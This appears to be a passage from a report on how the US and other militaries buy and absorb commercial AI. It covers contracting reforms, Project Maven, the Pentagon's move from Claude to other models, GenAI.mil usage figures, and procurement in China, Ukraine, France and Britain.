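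The Defense Innovation Unit made this a routine way to buy. Ashton Carter, by then secretary of defense, opened it in Silicon Valley in 2015. The unit publishes a short description of a military problem, and companies reply with a few pages or slides. The companies with the best replies pitch in person, and the unit aims to sign an agreement within a few months. The unit's head said in 2019 that one AI solicitation had drawn 60 companies. Trope quotes these remarks as evidence that the protests at Google over military work did not represent the industry.

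In February 2018 the Pentagon announced the unit's first big production deal, an agreement worth up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, a small company that had built a prototype for moving military software to the cloud. The Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million after complaints. Oracle then protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which also hears contract disputes. GAO ruled that the Pentagon had lacked authority for the award because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and the prototype was not complete. The Pentagon could still award production deals that followed from prototypes, but officials had to plan for production from the start.

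The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were prototype agreements of this kind, so the public license was not the default. No regulation stopped officials from demanding wider rights as a condition of a deal. A developer's restrictions in such an agreement are only as strong as its bargaining position when it signs. Claude's route through Palantir was different because Anthropic's policy bound the prime contractor through an ordinary commercial relationship.

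### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a separate process for software it commissions, the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is one of six routes a defense program can take. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's planning and execution phases. In the planning phase, a program office writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. It also replaces the traditional fixed list of requirements with an account of what users need and what the software would be worth to them. In the execution phase, developers release a minimal working version and then improve it in short cycles with users' help. In March 2025 Secretary Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software programs, and made other transactions and the Defense Innovation Unit's style of solicitation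 the default way to contract under it.

A rewrite of the whole FAR began the same spring, when President Trump ordered that it keep only what statutes or sound purchasing require. Regulators posted new model text in 2025, and nearly all agencies adopted it by deviation before any formal rulemaking. Regulators did not formally propose the commercial-buying rules until September 18, 2026, with comments due a month later, and eight of twelve planned rulemakings had begun by then, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The government would also have to review the rules at least every four years, according to the White House budget office (OMB, 2026). The license rule therefore applies today, but regulators can still change it.

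The rewritten Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets agencies use simplified procedures for commercial purchases of up to $9 million, or $15 million in a military contingency. It forbids contracts that reimburse a seller's costs and directs agencies to rely on the seller's own testing of commercial services. Relying on the seller's testing is a poor fit for advanced AI, and the Pentagon does its own testing of Claude.

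Congress acted as well, in the defense act that the president signed on December 18, 2025. Commercial contracts had been filling up again with government terms. An expert panel that Congress set up counted 165 clauses that could apply to them in 2018, against 57 in 1995. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes the response:

- The Pentagon must list the defense-specific clauses that apply to commercial purchases, and may not make contractors pass any others down to their commercial subcontractors.
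- It must set up a process, with senior officials involved in the market research, for deciding that no commercial product is available. This strengthens the duty that Palantir sued over.
- Nontraditional contractors are exempt from several requirements on cost data and business systems, unless a senior official waives the exemption and notifies Congress.
- The contract value at which a seller must supply certified cost data rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 2026.

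These reforms make it easier for the military to buy what AI companies already sell, and harder for officials to insist on a custom-built product. They do not settle whether the company's terms or the military's apply after the purchase.

### Whether reform worked

The best causal evidence on more open buying comes from *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), a study by Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong of the Air Force's research awards to small companies. In a conventional competition, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. From 2018 it also ran "open" competitions, in which companies proposed whatever they thought the service could use. Evaluators scored each application and funded those above a cutoff, so the economists could compare companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost, which should be much alike except for the award.

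An open award raised a company's chance of later raising venture capital by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of winning a defense contract outside the small-business program by about 7.5 points. These are large effects for a first-stage award of around $50,000. Conventional awards, typically about three times as large, had no measurable effect on either outcome, though they made a company more likely to win further awards of the same kind. Open competitions attracted younger firms with less government business, but this difference in applicants explained only part of the result.

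The design is strong, and the team knew the institution well because Rathje, one of the four researchers, had helped run the program. But the comparison holds for firms near the cutoff, which were small companies. A government endorsement could help them attract investors, but it would matter little to OpenAI or Google.

For his doctoral research, Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed business leaders at AI firms and interviewed some of them. He found that the firms regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting, and he concluded that contract law and purchasing practice were among the greatest obstacles to working with it. He recommended other transaction agreements because firms preferred agreements that they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on. He also asked whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and whether they were comfortable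 with lethal uses of their technology. Bowne finished in February 2023, before the leading model makers had much military business, and firms that answer a survey about defense contracting are probably more favorable to it than those that don't.

Lugo and Davis found a different weakness, which appears after a program decides to buy. They took two hypothetical programs, one for an AI system and one for conventional software, through the planning documents that the software pathway requires. At each step they recorded whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. Both programs had good support on cybersecurity and modular design. The AI program had little or none on managing training data, tracing which version of a model produced a given result, deciding when to retrain and detecting declines in performance. Other Pentagon documents cover some of this, but each program office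 has to find them and work out how they apply. The study assessed only the documents, and a good program office may fill the gaps without guidance. Still, an office with no settled procedure for tracking a model's behavior will rely on the model's developer.

Auditors have criticized commercial-item purchases most harshly over price. Once a product counts as commercial, the buyer gives up much of its right to see the seller's costs, and if there is only one seller, the buyer has no competing prices to compare. In 1998 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had paid Sundstrand, an aerospace company, $6.1 million for commercial catalog parts with a fair price of about $1.6 million. In 2019 the same office examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, another aerospace supplier, and found $16.1 million in excess profit on 46 of them. Most of the TransDigm contracts were too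 small to trigger the requirement for certified cost data, and Congress has since raised that threshold.

These audits are evidence against calling a product commercial when it has no real market, but weaker evidence against commercial buying in general. Auditors have also criticized noncommercial purchases. In 2024 the inspector general found that the Air Force had bought soap dispensers for its C-17 transports from Boeing at about 80 times the price of comparable commercial ones. Leading AI models have published prices and several competing makers, so overcharging on that scale is unlikely while the Pentagon can switch between them, but a version that exists only for classified networks has no public price for comparison.

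Buying commercially could also leave the services without rights they later needed. In 2006 GAO listed the C-130J among the aircraft whose maintenance the Air Force could not freely reorganize because it lacked rights to the technical data. Trope reprints the passage for AI companies. The 2025 defense act directs the Pentagon to seek a customized commercial license when the standard one gives it too little access to maintain a major system. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by requiring contractors to justify any restriction on technical data. Both measures concern manuals, designs and the software needed for repairs, and neither would give the Pentagon the right to use a model for a purpose that its license forbids.

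## How the US military absorbed commercial AI

A contract for commercial software can end in an abandoned experiment or in a system that commanders use every day. If the developer later forbids a use or withdraws, the military loses little when it has already abandoned the software but may lose a great deal when commanders rely on it. The bargaining power of both sides therefore depends on how far the military has absorbed the product.

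### Trial, integration and dependence

Absorption has three stages, though a product can stop at any of them. In a trial, some units use the product alongside their existing methods. An arrangement is still a trial if the military could let it lapse without having to replace anything. For example, in October 2026 the Pentagon started a pilot program that uses AI to manage classified and other sensitive information, as Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

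Integration begins when the military connects the product to its own data and networks and reorganizes work around it. Integration is visible when the military replaces an older system with the product or gives the product a lasting place in its budget.

The military depends on a product when it cannot stop using it without losing an ability it needs. This dependence can stay hidden for years, until officials try to stop using the product and find that they must allow months to replace it.

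A software platform and the AI model inside it can be at different stages, and in the Pentagon's most important AI system they were.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its combat forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, and Palantir soon became the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. "Maven" is the whole program, which includes computer-vision models that find and label objects in images. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the platform that combines those detections with other data on a single map.

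In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a vision model marks a possible target in a live video feed with a yellow box. The user checks the label and selects the target, and the software compares nearby aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had a version of the software that drew on 179 data sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said people had previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

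Large language models came later and have different uses. An analyst can use them to question the system in ordinary language, examine uploaded documents or get suggestions for a course of action. A former technology chief of the program said the models can also find patterns in thousands of detections over time. Another tool uses a language model to help officials work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

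The best public measure of Maven's performance comes from exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. An anonymous official also told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. This claim is much weaker because outsiders can't check it. Both figures cover speed and staffing, and neither comes with an error rate.

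Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven in May 2024 and a separate one worth about $100 million later that year, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). The smaller contract extended the system beyond the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or field. In May 2025 the Pentagon added $795 million to the first contract, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*. This raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected a large increase in demand.

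The number of users rose even faster. Maven had more than 20,000 in May 2025, four times as many as in March 2024, based on combined figures from CSIS and Tom's Hardware. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told the conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The number therefore doubled every six to eight months, close to Palantir's claim of every six months. In October the Marine Corps told all its units to give authorized staff accounts, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

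Maven shows both signs of integration. According to Palantir, Project Maven as a whole became a program of record (a formal program with its own place in the defense budget) after it moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for the Maven Smart System and promised it "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related network for directing weapons. By September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, the department's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

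It is harder to establish whether the military now depends on Palantir, because nobody has tried to remove its Maven system. But every combatant command uses Maven, and the systems it replaced are presumably no longer ready to take over. The Army also has an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which combined 75 earlier contracts.

### Claude and the four agreements of 2025

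In November 2024, Claude became the first model from a leading developer on classified networks, and it was the only language model Maven used until 2026, according to CSIS.

In 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI described its agreement, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), as a pilot program to explore how advanced AI could change the Pentagon's operations. Anthropic's Claude was already past the trial stage, since the military was using it inside a platform that it was rolling out to every command. The size and form of a contract are therefore poor guides to how far a military has absorbed a product.

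Under Secretary Emil Michael later confirmed that the department had come to depend on Claude. He said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In September, about six months later, Michael said that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had finished moving "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

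The Pentagon depended on Claude in the sense that it had to allow months for a replacement, but the dependence was fairly shallow because it replaced only the model and kept the platform. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he was a party to the dispute with Anthropic and had an interest in saying so. He also argued that, even without a dispute, a military with only one model would be in trouble if that model's developer fell behind its competitors.

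### GenAI.mil

Maven is for intelligence and operations. For office work, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, a website open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. A pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one Army office wondered whether it was a hacking attempt, according to Fortune (2026).

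GenAI.mil offers chat, searches of a user's own files, and longer research tasks that draw on the web. It runs at Impact Level 5, below the classified levels. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, after dropping its plan to add Claude. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the new ChatGPT version is for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

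Before GenAI.mil launched, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind. The platform passed one million users in two months (War Department, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and reached almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform. That same week, the Pentagon's AI chief said that more than two million had used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol may have been repeating the July figure, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could have brought in new users. By either count, more than half of the department's personnel had tried the platform within ten months.

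Far fewer people use the platform regularly. In June, Michael told an audience that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) treated that remark as a count of daily users, but the Pentagon's own numbers do not support that count. In May the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed 57 million prompts since its launch (*Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, CDO Magazine, 2026). That is about 44 prompts per person in more than five months, or roughly two a week. Mazol's estimate that about 500,000 people use it nearly every day, reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), is more believable.

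The military is well into integrating GenAI.mil. Five of the six branches had named it their main AI platform by early February, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is shutting down GAMECHANGER, its own AI search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and moving the data into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini.

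GenAI.mil still has limited connections to everyday systems, however. One official told Vincent that it could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other software. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, although the Pentagon counts hundreds of thousands of them on the platform. Many of those may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions.

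Users here show little sign of depending on any one model. They can now choose among three, and most of the work is the kind people did without AI a year earlier.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. The agreements cover fewer than eight new models. Michael said the group included infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as makers of proprietary and open-source models. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Secretary Hegseth (Warren 2026).

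A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still working out the details of their contracts. The Pentagon did not disclose any payments or say when the models would be available. It described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" but did not publish the contracts. Warren asked for their full text and asked how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models. She complained that the department's only evidence of success was the number of people using AI.

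The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", in which a customer becomes too dependent on one company and faces rising costs (The Washington Times, 2026). According to Michael's remarks in September, ChatGPT and Grok had reached Maven's users by then, so at least two of the eight companies had products past the trial stage. Mazol still described deploying models more widely on secret and top secret networks as a plan.

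The department also wants the models to do more. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up seven projects, including one to build agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). CDAO is working on it with Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy the first agents for targeting within a year of the project's start.

Outsiders know least about the military's use of commercial AI in cyber operations. OpenAI has publicly described its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help cyber defenders. Information about offensive use comes only from press reports, such as one that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company.

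### What is known about the Iran war

Officials have confirmed on the record that US forces used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Stanley's office runs the system, and "helped" could cover anything from finding a target to planning a tanker's route. His figure shows that Maven was central to the campaign, but not how many targets AI identified.

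The claim that Claude was used in the war comes from press accounts, which also say it was used in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Iran reports are plausible because Claude had been Maven's only language model. But Maven's vision models can mark a target, and its other software can match a weapon to it, without any language model. No public evidence shows whether analysts used Claude to summarize reports, to suggest targets, or not at all.

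One strike killed 120 children at an Iranian school. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. His statement is consistent with the company's sworn statements that it cannot see the military's prompts. It doesn't settle whether Claude was involved, and only the Pentagon has the records that could. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren asked whether the department uses AI at any stage of target selection and how it checks the results.

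Such answers may be harder to get now. After Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders from its website. In November 2026, spokespersons would not say who was directing the Maven program, Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). A former military official told her that this secrecy created a real risk of misuse.

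### How much of it is commercial

No published figure seems to show how much of its AI the Pentagon buys and how much it develops. The two are hard to separate because a single system can contain both. A Marine Corps message, for example, describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform.

| Part | Who develops or supplies it | What the Pentagon pays for |
|---|---|---|
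| Language models | Commercial developers, mostly for civilian customers | Access and adaptation to military networks |
| Maven's software platform | Palantir | Licenses and support |
| Maven's computer-vision models | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's program | Development |
| Military data | The armed forces and intelligence agencies | Collection and storage |

The Pentagon has almost completely shifted to commercial language models. Mazol recalled that the department's earlier users relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. GenAI.mil now runs on Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Adding suppliers has made the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer, but more of its staff now rely on commercial models.

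The military still pays for much of what turns a general model into a military tool, and computing power is the part it finds hardest to buy commercially. Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. He wants Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program in which the government would own secure data centers and contractors would operate them. Stanley is also worried about capacity and has said the department should choose models of the right size for each task to hold down running costs.

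## Commercial AI in other armed forces

The US military buys its leading AI models from American companies, which are subject to American law and earn large sums from other firms with federal contracts. Few other states have comparable developers. Their armed forces buy from smaller domestic companies or from American ones, or download open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's involvement. The record in China, Ukraine, Europe and Israel only partly supports the expectation that a foreign supplier is freer than a domestic one to refuse military work because the customer's government has less power over it.

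### China's policy and its laws

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of bringing civilian companies, universities and technology into military modernization. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy of encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defense policy and put more emphasis on moving civilian technology into the military. Reforms since 2013 have opened more military contracts to private firms. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

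The policy works largely through incentives. Subsidies and tax breaks encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A company that performs well on a public contract may also get access to invitation-only military contracts, which often have better profit margins than civilian work.

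China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources after ordering mobilization. Neither law clearly forces a software company to bid for an ordinary peacetime contract, but a company would have to challenge an official demand in courts that the Communist Party controls. No Chinese AI developer appears to have publicly refused to work with the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

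### What the PLA buys

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as AI models. They classified the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts, using "nontraditional vendors" to mean companies that report no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Contracts | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
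|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their total and average values and the share of awards with no disclosed value.)

Private companies won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the disclosed money. Two thirds of the private vendors were founded after 2010, and most were small. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a type of sale previously made by state-owned firms. Tengden's founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial governments invested in the company, so a private vendor can still have close ties to the state.

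These figures cannot show how much of its AI the PLA gets from private companies. They cover only the contracts that the PLA chose to publish, and the classification leaves out most of the 1,560 winners because they won only once. But the PLA does seem to want private suppliers. Its requests for bids are unusually specific about sensitive capabilities, which CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* interprets as an effort to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defense industry.

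Some of the contracts name commercial models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. Reuters, cited by Taiwan News, counted about a dozen such tenders in 2025. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement platform posts every day.

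Private companies won most of these contracts too, but DeepSeek itself was not the seller. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an integrator that supplies computers with Chinese-made Huawei chips. Integrators don't need DeepSeek's cooperation to sell systems that use its models, because DeepSeek publishes the model weights.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes later examples from a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run Zhipu's models on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A July notice specified DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber training range. The military also looked at models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax for software development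 on isolated networks, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

The notices are good evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy, but much weaker evidence of what it uses. The committees did not identify a live operation involving DeepSeek, and their Republican chairmen were arguing for wider restrictions on Chinese models. Some PLA experts have doubts about the technology. Cheung and Lau cite military research that found overly aggressive target assignments, unreliable performance under network stress and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

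DeepSeek's original model license, which covered the first release of its V3 model in December 2024, banned military use "in any way". A month later, the company released its R1 model under the MIT license, a standard open-source license that does not restrict what the model is used for. DeepSeek has not publicly tried to enforce the earlier ban against the PLA, and a Chinese court seems very unlikely to help it do so.

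Zhipu may have closer ties to the military. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They also reported that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. A developer that depends on this support has a lot to lose by refusing to cooperate, even if no law requires it to.

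### American models in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers have also used American models whose makers prohibited military use. In June 2024 six researchers, some of them from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the researchers had built it by training Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta, further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

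The researchers said that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Meta, whose policy prohibited military use at the time, called the work unauthorized but could do little more because the researchers already had the weights. The company also argued that one outdated model hardly mattered to a country investing as heavily in AI as China. Meta was probably right about this model, and the PLA asks for Chinese models in its later notices.

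Refusing to publish weights does not fully solve the problem for American developers, because distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, requires access only to those answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The resulting models are small and specialized, and can run locally without much computing power, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Distillation passes on only part of the larger model's ability. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, and this did not keep their technology out of Chinese military research.

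### Ukraine's drones and donated software

Ukraine had no time for ordinary procurement after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Soldiers and volunteers bought small camera drones from DJI, a Chinese company that makes them mainly for hobbyists and photographers, and used them to find targets and drop grenades. In April 2022 DJI suspended its business in both Ukraine and Russia, saying it did not want anyone to use its products in combat. Both sides kept using the drones, which buyers now got through dealers and middlemen in other countries.

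DJI, a foreign company with no military contract in Ukraine, could refuse to sell there without fear of punishment from Kyiv. The refusal had little effect because others could resell its mass-market drones. Ukraine has since built its own drone industry, which officials say made about two million drones in 2024. That industry still depends on many Chinese parts, so Beijing's export controls are now a more serious threat to Ukraine's supply than any decision by DJI.

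American companies supplied much of the software. Palantir and Anduril, a US maker of drones and other weapons, provided technology free or at low cost early in the war in Ukraine, according to Sumability's *US defense tech firms Palantir and Anduril struggle to gain foothold*. They hoped this would lead to sales elsewhere in Europe, but by 2024 it had brought in little. Palantir did gain strong publicity and experience of a major war. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters in 2023 that the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, a seller's claim that outsiders cannot check. Ukraine has used Palantir's Maven Smart System widely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

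A donor can presumably stop more easily than a company under contract, though abandoning an army in the middle of a war would badly damage the donor's reputation. The suppliers' home government can also intervene. In March 2025, during a dispute with Kyiv, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a US government service that provides commercial satellite images. Maxar, which supplies many of the images, confirmed that Washington had made the decision. Access returned within days, after talks between the two governments. Ukraine also worries about losing access to Starlink, the SpaceX satellite internet service that its forces use along the front.

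### France, Mistral and Helsing

Mistral AI, a Paris company whose main business is civilian, is the best-known European developer of large language models. The French armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first protocol with it in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the armed forces and related public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's mapping service.

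In a statement quoted by Marchandon, Mistral said that its products would run on France's own infrastructure, giving the country full control over critical data and technology. It also planned to adapt its models with further training. The relationship goes beyond ordinary purchasing, since Mistral AI's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) describes joint research on robotics and on models that handle several kinds of data.

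In June 2026 France declared defense AI an "essential security interest", which lets it bypass some of the usual European purchasing rules. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) explains that ordinary procurement seldom combined speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. The minister said the change could cut the time for some purchases from months to weeks. The ministry wants to control the dependencies it accepts, which is more realistic than avoiding dependence altogether. Its classified AI supercomputer, for instance, comes from the French company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

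The European Union's AI Act would not help Mistral refuse a military use, since it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, concludes that a European developer would be relying on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to. The terms of Mistral's agreement are not public. Once a model is running on the ministry's servers, Mistral's main leverage comes from its control over updates and new models, much like Anthropic's in the United States. A 2023 law also widened the French state's authority to requisition goods and services in a serious crisis and to make companies put military orders first.

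Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, differs in that defense is its whole business. It makes strike drones and software for combat aircraft, and it has supplied drones to Ukraine. It has said that it sells only to democracies, which limits who can buy its products but not how they use them. With no civilian market to fall back on, Helsing can't easily refuse its own government, and its founders started it to serve European armed forces.

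In November 2026 Helsing introduced Clarity, software for military intelligence that competes with Palantir's. The company has offered to deliver a first version to the German brigade stationed in Lithuania within months, as InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026) reports.

### Palantir in Britain and NATO

Britain has gone further with Palantir than most of Europe. Its defense ministry signed an agreement worth about £75 million in 2022. In December 2025 it signed a £240.6 million successor, awarded without competition, that runs from April 2026 to March 2029. UK Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), the official notice, describes software for "live operational decision making" that can work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. That compatibility is useful in a coalition, but it also makes Palantir harder to replace, because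 each ally that adopts its systems gives the others another reason to keep them.

In September 2025 Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and base its European defense headquarters there, according to the government's announcement, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), writing in *Revealed*, found from documents released under freedom-of-information law that Palantir then led an unpublicized review of how the defense ministry buys software. The review called for less paperwork and for expanding existing contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations.

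Ministers defended the award by citing Palantir's capabilities and past performance. Luke Pollard, then a defense minister, said that contract terms and the ministry's control of the underlying data system would keep British data sovereign, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal*. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that Palantir might take the data, but it doesn't address the possibility that Palantir might stop maintaining the software, or that Washington might tell it to. A parliamentary committee called the company's growing role across the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness," according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). The committee was concerned with health and other civilian services as well as defense.

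NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations, and said the purchase had taken only six months. Its top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had found nothing else that combined such varied data as flexibly. Some European officials agree that the continent has no product with Palantir's scale and operational experience.

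Several governments are looking for one anyway. The Jerusalem Post, which carried Reuters' reporting, describes their plans:

- Germany has a shortlist without Palantir on it. A person familiar with the matter said the candidates were less capable but could meet about 80 percent of the military's needs within a year.
- France is developing a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers and wants a version for use in the field by mid-2027.
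- The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years.

Some buyers of a European product would still depend on a foreign supplier. German officials fear that Arcadia would make them dependent on a French company instead of an American one, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Karp has called Europe's turn away from American technology reckless. He has an obvious commercial interest, but armies that replace a proven system with a weaker one take a real risk while Russia is at war nearby.

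The European worry gained some substance in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, and Indian developers lost them overnight, Constantin writes. On June 16 France's prime minister announced that the DGSI, the domestic intelligence agency, would replace Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* (2026) gives the order as the stated trigger, although it did not apply to Palantir. Before the order, a member of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, had already warned that Palantir could stop maintaining its tool from one day to the next and leave the DGSI disarmed within months.

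### Israel's American clouds

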